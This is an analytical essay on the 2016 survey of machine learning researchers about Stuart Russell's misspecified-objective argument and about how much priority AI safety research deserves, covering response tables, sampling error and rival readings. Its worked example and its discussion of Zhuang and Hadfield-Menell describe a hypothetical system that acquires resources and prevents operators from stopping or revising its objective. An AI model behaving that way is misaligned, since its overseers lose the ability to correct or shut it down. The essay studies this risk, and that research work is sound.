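# What machine learning researchers said in 2016 about misspecified objectives and the priority of AI safety research

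## Russell's argument and the survey that put it to researchers

In May and June 2016, a small group of researchers sent an online questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence to people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Most of the questions were about when machines would be able to fold laundry, drive trucks, write a bestseller, or do every task better than people can, and a few were about risk. In one block of questions, the organizers quoted a short passage by Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and asked whether his argument pointed at an important problem, how valuable it was to work on that problem, and how hard it was. In another block, they asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, which they defined as AI-related research aimed mainly at reducing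 the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities.

An AI system's objective is misspecified if it leaves out or misstates something the system's designers care about. Russell argues that a capable system optimizing such an objective may produce very bad outcomes, even while working exactly as its designers built it.

### The argument

Russell wrote the passage in November 2014 for Edge.org, a website that publishes essays by scientists and replies from other scientists. It was part of an exchange that began with *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had recently called AI a threat to human existence, and Lanier answered that such fears belong to a mythology that resembles a religion. He argued that the danger lies in physical devices that can do harm. In his view, a swarm of cheap assassination drones is equally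 bad whether terrorists, an AI or pure chance directs it, so worrying about the algorithm is misplaced.

In his reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", Russell complained that many contributors had answered weak opponents, who extrapolate from Moore's law or expect machines to wake up and turn evil, and had ignored the better arguments of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He therefore began the passage by setting consciousness aside and wrote that the concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

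"High-quality" has a technical meaning here. In standard decision theory a utility function U gives every possible outcome a number, and an agent scores an action by its expected utility:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome)

The best decision is the action that scores highest on the utility function U. A machine with better predictions and a faster search will find higher-scoring actions, but these improvements don't correct U if it was wrong to begin with.

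Russell then claims that the utility function may not match the values of the human race, which are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will act to keep itself running and to acquire physical and computational resources. The system needs no survival instinct to do this, because being switched off or running out of computing power would usually lower its score on its assigned task, whatever the task is.

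The last step in Russell's argument is that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them (k < n), will "often" set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, he writes, the result may be highly undesirable. He compares this to the old stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which a wish comes true exactly as spoken.

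The survey's version of the passage stops there, according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI stands for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI). In the next sentence of the original, Russell warns that a highly capable decision maker, especially one connected to the internet, can have an irreversible impact on humanity. He later proposes that the field change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. Respondents saw neither the warning nor the proposal, though the survey introduced the argument as one about why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. Still, a researcher could agree that the passage describes a real problem, perhaps even a familiar engineering nuisance, without holding any view about irreversible harm to humanity.

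### A worked example

Suppose a machine has ten hours for a job and divides them between speed (s) and care (c), so that s + c = 10 and neither is negative. The people who want the job done value both, and the true value of the result is s × c, but the programmer's objective includes only s. In Russell's terms, there are n = 2 variables and the objective depends on k = 1 of them.

The machine maximizes s, so it picks s = 10, which leaves c = 0 and a true value of 10 × 0 = 0. An even split, s = c = 5, would have been worth 25. The search worked correctly, since s = 10 is the best answer to the problem as written.

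If the machine starts at s = 2 and c = 8, the true value is 16. As it shifts hours from care to speed, the true value rises to 25 at s = 5, then falls to 16 at s = 8 and 0 at s = 10. Someone who watched only the first three hours of reallocation would conclude that the objective was good. A weak optimizer that got stuck halfway would look better than a strong one that reached s = 10.

The example also illustrates Russell's claim about resources. With twenty hours, the machine picks s = 20 and c = 0, which is still worth nothing, although an even split would now be worth 100. If the operators would notice the lack of care and stop the machine once it had put six hours into speed, s would end at 6. A machine able to foresee this would score any action that prevented the operators from interfering above one that let them.

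This result depends on speed and care competing for the same ten hours. If c stayed at 5 whatever the machine did with s, maximizing s would give a true value of 50. If careful work were also faster work, maximizing s would raise c as well. The formula for the true value matters just as much. If it were s + c, every split would be worth 10 and the machine's extreme choice would do no harm. The bad result therefore requires a trade-off between what the objective includes and what it omits, and gains in the first must eventually stop making up for losses in the second in people's eyes. Russell's claim, qualified with "often" and "may", allows for cases where these conditions don't hold.

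Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, later worked out the general case. In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a resource constraint forces trade-offs among them. A robot receives an objective that rewards only J of the L. They proved that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, as c does above. That alone need not be bad, as they note. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is bad without limit. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Optimizing any fixed incomplete objective then eventually leaves the person worse off than any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the designer put in and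 whatever algorithm the robot runs. (In the example care cannot fall below zero, so the damage stops there.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proofs also point to remedies. One is to make the robot hold the omitted attributes fixed. If the example starts at s = 2 and c = 5 with three hours unspent, a robot that isn't allowed to change c raises s to 5, and the true value rises from 10 to 25. They acknowledge that this is hard to do when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. Another remedy is for a person to revise the objective as the robot works. In the example, an hourly check would catch the peak at s = 5. This works in their model if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not hinder them from revising the objective. Russell's claim about self-preservation puts the last condition in doubt.

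An objective can be wrong because of what it includes as well as what it leaves out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that misstate a goal by giving a little credit for a stepping stone towards it. In its central example, reaching the real goal brings a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. The small error in the reward is enough to make an agent that maximizes its average reward stay at the stepping stone forever.

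These results came years after the survey, so respondents in 2016 had only Russell's few sentences and their own experience of writing objectives for learning systems to draw on. The algebra is hard to dispute, but researchers could accept all of it and still disagree about whether anyone would leave a powerful system running on a fixed objective, or whether a system would ever be capable enough to resist correction.

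### The survey

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports the main results and describes the population as all researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences. Respondents completed the questionnaire between 3 May and 28 June 2016, and about a fifth of those invited took part. They were machine learning specialists, mostly academics, and not a sample of the whole field of AI, which also includes robotics and older approaches based on logic. Probably few of them worked on AI risk for a living.

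On the questionnaire's closing screen, the organizers Grace and Salvatier gave their affiliation as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had argued for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Dafoe was at Yale and Zhang at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Respondents saw these names only after they had answered, and the invitation email did not mention the survey's content or goals, so knowing who was asking is unlikely to have influenced many answers. However, the organizers chose the questions and stated the argument in the words of one of its best-known defenders.

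The organizers wanted the survey to take about 12 minutes, so each person received a random subset of the questions, such as four of the 32 forecasting tasks. The AI Impacts printout labels both blocks on safety "6 of 7", as it does other sets of questions that seem to have been alternatives to one another. This suggests that each respondent saw either Russell's argument or the question about society's priorities. This random assignment does not bias the results, but the percentages for each question are based on far fewer people than took the survey.

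Many of the forecasting questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which the organizers defined as existing when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Russell's passage does not use the term, and his argument does not require machines that capable, since a system with a bad objective can do damage long before it can do everything. But the HLMI questions came first in the questionnaire, together with one about the probability that HLMI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", so some respondents must have had HLMI in mind when they reached Russell's passage on page six.

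The systems these researchers worked with were very different from the one in Russell's argument. To give respondents a sense of the state of the art, the survey's organizers cited a program that, after hundreds of hours of play, outperformed professional game testers on 47% of a set of Atari games.

### Why the question was live

Earlier surveys of AI researchers had also touched on danger. In the early 1970s the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. The poll people were quoting in 2016 came from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom had questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses from 549 invitations.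 They defined HLMI as a machine that could match an ordinary person in most professions, which is a lower bar than beating people at every task. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such a machine would exist by 2040. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

That 31% hides a split.

| Group | Responses | Mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
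|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 35% |
| Participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 19% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 21% |

More than two thirds of the responses came from the first two groups, who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted and so knew who was running the survey. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors, who were more like the people the 2016 survey reached, put the probability of a bad outcome for humanity at about one in five, which is still high. That estimate rests on only 55 responses, and at least one prominent sceptic refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told the organizers that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

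Public accounts of the poll tended to omit its qualifications. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) opened its case with "expert opinion" and described the poll as a survey of the world's top-cited living AI scientists, a description that fits 29 of the 170 responses. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the 2016 survey's organizers adopted a more demanding definition of HLMI, partly because they suspected that people had read the earlier wording as a fairly low level of performance. With the new definition, the most comparable version of the question gave a median of 2057 for an even chance of HLMI. Some of the difference from the earlier figure of 2040 may come from the change of wording, and some from the change of respondents.

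Researchers quarrelled that autumn over what experts believed. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, thought the press had exaggerated the danger and that Bostrom's polls were partly to blame, so he ran his own poll. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent 193 of its fellows one question on his behalf in March 2016. It asked when we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni published the figures in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded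 that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Dafoe, one of the organizers of the NIPS and ICML survey, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about dates, not about a threat, and that a person may think a danger is distant but still serious, as many people do about climate change. Russell himself had answered the poll with "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning counted him as not worried. They also noted that Bostrom's book does not claim a breakthrough is near. As evidence about worry, they cited Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, in which more than half of the most cited authors had put at least a 15% chance on a bad or extremely bad outcome. Etzioni answered on 2 November, apologizing for having quoted an anonymous insult to Bostrom but maintaining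 that his article had offered unique data on a matter that scientists ought to settle with data.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the logic. Russell's argument contains no date, so a researcher's answer to a question about dates cannot show whether they accept it. But the evidence Dafoe and Russell offered was thin. They relied on 29 eminent researchers, while Etzioni had heard from 80. The probability a respondent gave for bad outcomes also did not show what they thought would cause them. Someone who feared mass unemployment or autonomous weapons could have given the same figure as someone who feared a misspecified objective.

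The survey put Russell's argument to NIPS and ICML authors and closed almost three months before Etzioni's article came out, so neither the article nor the reply can have influenced the answers. The answers did not influence the quarrel either, because AI Impacts first published its page on the survey on 14 December. Russell had asserted in his 2014 comment that senior AI researchers were voicing more concern about risk than they had a few years earlier. Grace, who compiled the AI Impacts page, was aware of the same impression, but wrote that it was hard to tell from voiced opinion alone whether the people speaking up were a loud minority or a small part of something much larger.

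## How researchers judged Russell's argument

Of the researchers who read Russell's passage in the survey, 70% said that it points at an important problem, and 63% said that working on the problem was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Both figures come from one short block of the questionnaire. Someone who sees only one of them will conclude that the field had accepted Russell's argument or dismissed it, depending on which figure they see.

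The organizers began the block with "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" They then asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem was, in each case compared with other problems in AI. Every question offered five answers. Grace and colleagues give the response distributions in a supplementary table:

| Important problem? | | Value of working on it today | | Difficulty | |
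|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% | Much easier | 7% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% | Easier | 19% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% | As valuable as other problems | 28% | As hard as other problems | 42% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 34% | More valuable | 7% | Harder | 23% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% | Much harder | 10% |

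The last two distributions don't add up to 100% because of rounding. The fourth answer on importance is worded here as researchers saw it, according to AI Impacts' printout of the questionnaire. Grace and colleagues shortened it to "Yes, an important problem", so anyone who relies on their table will think the 34% endorsed something weaker than they did.

### Where to draw the line

The 70% includes the 31% of respondents who called the problem "moderately important." Only 39% rated it higher, including 5% who put it among the most important problems in the field. About 36% said that work on the problem was at least as valuable as work on other problems, but only about 8% said that it was more valuable. The median answers were that the problem was moderately important, less valuable to work on than other problems, and about as hard.

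The middle answer is neutral on the value and difficulty scales, but it is a yes on the importance scale, which has three yes answers and two no answers. There was no "don't know" option. A person with no real opinion who ticked the middle box would count towards the 70%, and a person who ticked at random would say yes 60% of the time. Experiments on survey wording give some idea of how strongly people tend to answer in these ways, but the layout alone is a good reason to quote the 39% next to the 70%.

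The top answer has the opposite difficulty, so the 5% who chose it is a poor measure of how many researchers were seriously worried. Respondents could choose any of the other four answers by judging the problem on its own, but to call it "among the most important problems in the field" they had to rank it against others, and few problems can be near the top of anyone's ranking. The ranking was also limited to problems "in the field". A researcher could think that misspecified objectives would matter enormously to society one day and still not consider them a central problem of machine learning in 2016.

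### How many people answered

Grace and colleagues don't report how many people answered these questions, but the number can be estimated roughly. The questionnaire had seven parts, and in some of them different people received different blocks. Grace (2017) reports in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that 355 researchers answered part three, a question about the long-run outcome of HLMI. Part four had three alternative blocks, and AI Impacts counts 118 answers to the one about misunderstandings of AI research, almost exactly a third of 355. In part five each person received four forecasting tasks. The published counts for the tasks add up to about 1,200, so about 300 people must have got that far. If the organizers then split them evenly between the two blocks on safety, about 150 people saw Russell's argument.

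Grace and colleagues give only one percentage to a decimal place, the 1.4% who chose "much more valuable", and it fits this estimate. That 1.4% was probably two people, which would imply between 138 and 148 respondents in total. One person would imply about 70, and three would imply more than 200.

With n respondents drawn at random, a share p has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

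For n = 150 and p = 0.5, this comes to 1.96 × √(0.25/150) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points either way. For the main results it gives:

| Result | Share | Range with 150 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 70% | 63% to 77% |
| Chose one of the top two answers on importance | 39% | 31% to 47% |
| Called the work less valuable or much less valuable | 63% | 55% to 71% |

None of these ranges includes 50%, so sampling error doesn't affect the broad pattern, but it does make finer comparisons uncertain. For example, 33% called the problem harder than others and 26% called it easier, but the margin of error on that 7-point gap is about 12 points, so the answers don't show that researchers thought the problem unusually hard.

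These margins account only for random sampling error. If the researchers who didn't respond to the survey held different views from those who did, the true error could be larger.

### What a yes meant

Russell's passage contains several claims, and the respondents gave one verdict on all of them. A researcher who had watched a learning program exploit a badly written reward might say yes solely because they recognized the claim about omitted variables, while thinking the claim about self-preservation was nonsense. Another might say yes because human values are hard to specify. A researcher who accepted every step could still say no because they doubted that anyone would run a powerful system on a fixed objective.

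The phrase "points at" is also weak, because an argument can be wrong and still point at an important problem. A researcher could agree that there is something to look into without accepting Russell's account of what would go wrong.

Earlier in the questionnaire, the organizers quoted an argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do nearly all research speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, and asked how likely it was to be "broadly correct". Of the respondents, 29% put the likelihood above 60%, and half put it at 40% or lower. These answers don't show how researchers would have rated Russell's argument on the same question, because the two arguments are about different things and Russell's is in some ways much more modest. But asking whether Russell's argument was correct would have come closer to measuring whether researchers accepted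 his reasoning.

Negative answers are almost as hard to interpret. The 19% who chose "not an important problem" seem to have accepted that the problem exists. Only the 11% who chose "not a real problem" clearly rejected it, and even they may have been rejecting the scenario of a highly advanced AI rather than the observation about objectives.

The follow-up questions are ambiguous in the same way, because they refer only to "this problem". One respondent may have been rating the everyday work of designing better rewards, and another the task of controlling a machine much more capable than people. The printout shows no rule letting people who answered "not a real problem" skip the follow-ups, but it omits some of the survey's logic. If these respondents did see the follow-ups, they had to rate the value and difficulty of working on a problem they believed did not exist. If they all chose "much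 less valuable", they would make up half of the 22% who gave that answer. Excluding them would lower the share of respondents who called the work less valuable from 63% to 58% (52 out of 89), which is still a majority.

Respondents could use an optional comment box to explain how they had interpreted the question. AI Impacts' account of the results does not include these comments, which would be the best evidence of what people had in mind.

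### Important, but less valuable to work on today

At least 33% of the respondents must have said both that the argument points at an important problem and that work on it is less valuable than other work, since the 70% and the 63% add up to 133% (assuming that the same people answered both questions). That is nearly half of the 70% who called the problem important.

But the same arithmetic gives a very different result for people who thought the problem very important. The 39% who chose one of the top two answers and the 63% who called the work less valuable add up to 102%, so as few as 2% of respondents may have held both views. Almost everyone who thought the problem very important may also have thought work on it at least as valuable as other work, and the people who called the work less valuable may mostly have answered "moderately important" or "no". It is consistent to think a problem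 moderately important and other problems more important. Grace and colleagues published the distributions separately, so their results do not show how large the overlap was.

A person who did give both of the stronger answers could be perfectly consistent. One way to see this is to split the value of present work into factors:

value of a year's work today = size of the problem × share of it the work would solve × chance that the solution is still usable when people need it

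Suppose a researcher rates the size of the misspecified objectives problem at 100 and that of speech recognition in noisy rooms at 5. She thinks a year's work today would solve 1% of the first problem and 10% of the second. She expects advanced AI to be decades away and to use unfamiliar methods, so she gives today's work on objectives a 20% chance of still being usable then, while the work on speech is certain to be usable next year. Multiplying these estimates gives a value of 100 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2 for work on objectives and 5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 for work on speech. Although she considers misspecified objectives a problem twenty times as large, she values work on them today less than half as much as work on speech recognition.

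Her conclusion depends heavily on the 20%. If she raised it to 60%, work on objectives would score higher, at 0.6 against 0.5. An advocate of early work would dispute that number, or would say that the formula omits the years a new research area needs to train people and find good questions before it solves anything. Such an advocate and the researcher could agree completely about Russell's argument and still disagree about how well research keeps its usefulness over time. The difficulty of the problem doesn't settle this disagreement, since a hard problem yields less for each year of work but also needs an earlier start.

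Indirect evidence suggests that respondents were thinking about timing. The median forecast put an even chance of HLMI about four decades away. In the block on misunderstandings, 74 people described what they thought the public or other worried people got wrong about AI. The most common complaint, made by 13 of them, was that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Grace (2017) wrote about these answers in September, and her impression was that AI researchers often take it for granted that one shouldn't worry about things decades before they are likely to happen. If so, many of them would have called work on Russell's problem less valuable whatever they thought of his reasoning. The organizers asked a random subset of respondents which considerations had been important in their answers about Russell's argument, but AI Impacts' account of the results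 does not include what they wrote.

The list of misunderstandings also suggests that timing does not explain all the disagreement. Eleven people said it was a misunderstanding to believe that AI will control us or come into conflict with us. They seem to disagree with part of Russell's argument, since a system that acquires resources and resists being switched off is in conflict with someone. Five others named the belief that AI will go outside its programming, but Russell's argument does not require this, because the system he describes causes harm by following its programming too well.

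The 63% also calls for caution because the organizers did not ask respondents to rate any other research problem in the same way. Researchers tend to work on what they find worthwhile, so most might rate almost any problem outside their specialty as less valuable than others. If 60% had said the same about machine translation, the result for Russell's problem would look unremarkable. Without such a comparison, the safest conclusion is that very few respondents thought the problem deserved more attention than the rest of AI.

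### Competing readings

Grace and colleagues' paper reports the results on Russell's argument only in its supplement, and the interpretation of them appeared in blog posts. The main text does include a result on how much society should prioritize AI safety research among its four key findings.

Grace (2017) gave the most favourable interpretation of the survey in *Some survey results!*, finding "broad support" among machine learning researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. She noted that two thirds of them thought Russell's problem at least moderately important (the table has 70%) and that a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. She also relied on other survey answers, including the median estimate of a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely bad.

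"Broad support" is fair if it means that most respondents didn't dismiss the problem, but "premises and conclusions" goes too far. Respondents did not judge Russell's premises one by one, and if the conclusion is that researchers should give this problem special attention now, about 8% agreed with it. Counting the middle answer on both scales as support also helps Grace's case. This is reasonable for "moderately important" but generous for "as valuable as other problems", which is a neutral answer.

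Grace added that the data confirmed a perception that AI risk had moved into the mainstream of researchers' concerns, but one survey can't show that opinion has changed. In the version now on AI Impacts' results page, the data confirm a perception of "widespread support", which is easier to defend because it is a claim about a single date.

Scott Alexander discussed the results on his blog, Slate Star Codex, where he disclosed a personal relationship with Grace. He wrote that large minorities to small majorities of experts agreed with the arguments about AI risk and thought them worth investigating, but very few considered the matter urgent. He was surprised that only 5% chose the top answer on importance, and suggested that answers to the value question might explain this, since researchers may have found the problem plausible but seen little point in working on it yet.

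Alexander also tried to estimate how many experts should have been alarmed. He reckoned that half of them gave at least a 10% chance to human-level AI within ten years, 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70% agreed with Russell. Multiplying these gives 14%, well above the 5% who chose the top answer on importance and the 1.4% who chose the top answer on value. As he acknowledged, he had no data on individuals, and the multiplication assumes that the three opinions are unrelated. A larger problem is that his paraphrase of Russell is stronger than the passage in the survey. In the paraphrase, Russell says that without a lot of research AIs will "probably" have goals so misaligned that they could become dangerous and hostile. The passage does not mention research, and says only that the utility function "may" be misaligned and that the result "may" be highly undesirable.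 People who agreed with it had not agreed that disaster was likely, so fewer than 14% may have held the views that he thought should alarm them.

He offered two explanations for the remaining gap. The experts may have considered the arguments and judged that things would probably be fine. Or they may have been like people who agree that the money they spend on luxuries would do more good as charity, but keep spending it because giving it away would be a lot of work and look strange. The three distributions are not evidence for either explanation over the other, or over the possibility that the experts had a reason to wait, like the researcher in the example above.

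ThomasW, who co-wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts about how to make safety research work within the machine learning community, read the 2016 numbers more sceptically. The series had said that the words "safety" and "value alignment" put most researchers off, and in a discussion of it a reader objected that the numbers seemed to contradict this. ThomasW replied that surveys do not always convey how people feel about a research area or the people who work in it. ThomasW added that asking whether an argument points at an important problem is quite different from asking whether we should be working right now on averting existential risk, and that more than 60% had put Russell's problem low among present concerns.

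The distinction between the two questions is sound, and it is the best objection to Grace's reading. But rating the work "less valuable than other problems in AI" does not make it a low concern, much less show distaste for the subject. The description of the field's attitude rested mainly on the experience of one researcher, Dan Hendrycks. That experience was more recent than the survey, but Grace's doubt about relying on voiced opinion applies to it too. ThomasW did not think it was a good basis for predicting the results of a repeat survey. When the organizers asked the same questions again in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 58% of respondents chose one of the top two answers on importance, while 40% still called the work less valuable.

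## How much priority researchers wanted for AI safety research

Respondents who did not receive Russell's passage seem to have received one broader question instead. The organizers asked them how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. They could answer "much less", "less", "about the same", "more" or "much more".

### What counted as safety research

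The organizers printed a definition above the question, which AI Impacts gives in full. Besides requiring that the research aim mainly at reducing risks and not at improving capabilities, it ruled out safety that comes as a by-product of better capabilities. Four examples followed:

- making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, if the purpose is safety and robustness
- research on long-term existential risks from AI, such as human extinction
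- formal verification for AI, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification
- policy research on how to get the most public benefit out of AI

Since the definition depends on aims, the same technique can count as either safety or capabilities research. Studying what a network's neurons respond to is capabilities research if the aim is to raise the network's accuracy, and safety research if the aim is to find out when it will fail. A pedestrian detector that makes fewer mistakes is a gain in capability, even though it also makes a self-driving car safer. A respondent could therefore care a great deal about safety and still answer "about the same" because they thought that better systems were the best route to safe ones.

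The policy example fits the definition badly, because maximizing benefits is not the same as minimizing risks. A researcher who only wanted more hospitals to have access to AI could have answered "more" because of that example.

A bigger difficulty is that researchers with very different opinions can give the same answer. One might want proofs that aircraft software works and think talk of extinction is silly, while another fears extinction and expects nothing from verification, yet both would answer "more". Someone who wanted much more verification and much less research on existential risk had to average the two somehow. None of the examples mentions misspecified objectives, so support for AI safety research in this sense is not support for work on Russell's problem in particular. The exact list of examples may not matter much, since *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace,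 Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test in which adding an example about biased AI models made no significant difference.

### The answers

Grace and colleagues give this response distribution in their supplementary table:

| How much should society prioritize AI safety research? | Share |
|---|---|
| Much less | 5% |
| Less | 6% |
| About the same as it is now | 41% |
| More | 35% |
| Much more | 12% |

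In total, 47% wanted more priority for AI safety research and 11% wanted less, a ratio of over four to one. If about 150 people answered, as in the rough estimate for the Russell block, the 36-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is too large to be due to chance. The layout of the answers doesn't explain the gap either, because the scale has two answers on each side of a neutral middle and random ticking would favour neither side.

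But the median answer was "about the same". With 150 respondents, the margin of error on the 47% who wanted more is about 8 points, so the survey can't show whether a majority of the researchers it was meant to represent wanted more. Grace and colleagues put the result under the heading "Society should prioritize research aimed at minimizing the potential risks of AI", which sounds like a majority view and omits the question's comparison with the current level of priority.

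### Conflicting published figures

The percentages above are not the only ones in print for this question.

| Where the figures appear | Less or much less | About the same | More or much more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, supplementary table | 11% | 41% | 47% |
| Grace and colleagues, main text | 12% | not given | 48% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 survey report | 13% | 38% | 49% |

Grace wrote in her 2017 summary of the results that nearly half of researchers wanted more safety research and only 11% thought society was already giving it too much priority. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) put the share who wanted more at 47%, although two of them, Zhang and Dafoe, had also worked on the paper whose text has 48%.

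Rounding is enough to explain the difference between the paper's table and its text. Suppose that 155 people answered and that they split 8, 10, 63, 55 and 19 across the five answers. These counts round to the table's 5%, 6%, 41%, 35% and 12%. But the 74 people who wanted more are 47.7% of the total, and the 18 who wanted less are 11.6%, so the combined shares round to 48% and 12%. (The counts are invented, and others would fit as well.)

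Rounding may not explain the whole discrepancy, though. The paper also reports whether researchers thought progress in machine learning had been faster in the first or second half of their careers. The text gives 67% for the second half and 10% for the first, while the table gives 65% and 11%. Each figure is the share for a single answer, not a sum, so rounding can't produce a two-point gap. Unless one of the numbers is a mistake, the text and the table use different sets of responses for that question, and the same could be true of the question about priority.

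Rounding can't explain the 2022 report's version of the 2016 answers, which it restates as 5%, 8%, 38%, 35% and 14%, because no single share rounds to both 41% and 38%. But a few people could account for the change. Adding nine respondents to the hypothetical 155, with three answering "less", two "more" and four "much more", would produce exactly the restated figures.

The organizers don't explain the change, but their other publications contain some hints. The 2022 report describes cleaning that survey's data by, for instance, removing percent signs from numerical answers and discarding impossible sequences of probabilities. Neither step would alter a multiple-choice answer unless the organizers dropped all of that person's answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues mention that small code changes and better cleaning moved one forecast from the 2022 survey by a year, but they don't mention the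 priority question. On its page about the 2016 survey, AI Impacts notes that a few people may have answered an earlier wording of a different question in an initial round, and that it left those answers out. So there was probably an early batch of respondents whom an analyst could include or exclude. The number of respondents also varies within the paper, which reports that 352 people responded but compares 406 respondents with non-respondents in its demographic table.

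The 2022 report also changes two of the 2016 figures on the intelligence explosion argument by one point each, which suggests that the underlying data changed slightly, not just this row. My guess is that one set of figures came from an early batch of responses, which would explain all the differences. The restated figures are probably not a typing error, because AI Impacts published them in August 2022 and kept them when it revised the report in 2023.

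The choice of version makes little difference for most purposes, because support for more research is just under half in all three and the figures differ by much less than the margin of sampling error. It matters a little more when measuring change, because AI Impacts uses the restated 49% as its baseline for the rise in support after 2016.

### What it meant to answer "more"

Respondents had to compare the priority they wanted for AI safety research with their own estimate of its current priority. Two researchers who both thought society should spend $50 million a year on it would give opposite answers if one believed that it now spends $10 million and the other believed that it spends $100 million. The organizers provided no figure for current funding or for the number of people doing such work, so a specialist in speech recognition would have had to guess. Someone who judged by newspaper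 coverage of Hawking and Musk might have thought the subject was already getting plenty of attention.

For the same reason, choosing "much more" doesn't imply wanting a large amount of research. A researcher who thought the field had ten people and wanted thirty could reasonably have chosen it, and so could one who wanted thousands.

Respondents also didn't have to say what society should give up to fund more safety research, which made it easier to favour more of it. The money might come from other AI research, other sciences, defence or higher taxes, and people who would accept one of these might reject the others.

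This helps explain an apparent conflict with the answers about Russell's argument, where only about 8% said that the problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Respondents could imagine new money for safety research coming from outside the field. The 47% who wanted more of it therefore didn't have to believe that the next year of work on safety was worth more than the next year of work on something else in AI, which would have been close to what the 8% said about Russell's problem. They were also judging a much wider range of research than Russell's problem, and they were probably different people from those who answered the questions about his argument. The published results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

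Finally, the organizers asked about society's priorities, not those of the machine learning field. A respondent could want governments to fund more policy research in law schools and still see no reason for anyone at NIPS to change topic. Answering "more" did not commit respondents to working on safety, encouraging their students to do so or even reading the papers. These answers are therefore weaker evidence that researchers had taken up AI safety than the answers about Russell's argument, for which respondents at least had to compare the problem with others in their own field.

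### The 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome

Another question from the same survey often appears alongside this one. The organizers asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The medians come from Grace and colleagues' paper, and the means from the AI Impacts report on the 2022 survey, which reprints the 2016 results for comparison.

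| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 27% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 14% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% |

The medians add up to only 80% because each is calculated separately, and a different person may give the middle answer for each outcome. The median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome means that at least half of the respondents gave it a probability of 5% or more. The mean is higher because some gave much more. For example, five people who answered 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 30% would have the same median and mean as the survey.

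The means for the two bad outcomes add up to 23%. That is close to the 21% from the most cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll and well below the 31% from all its respondents, although the two surveys defined HLMI differently.

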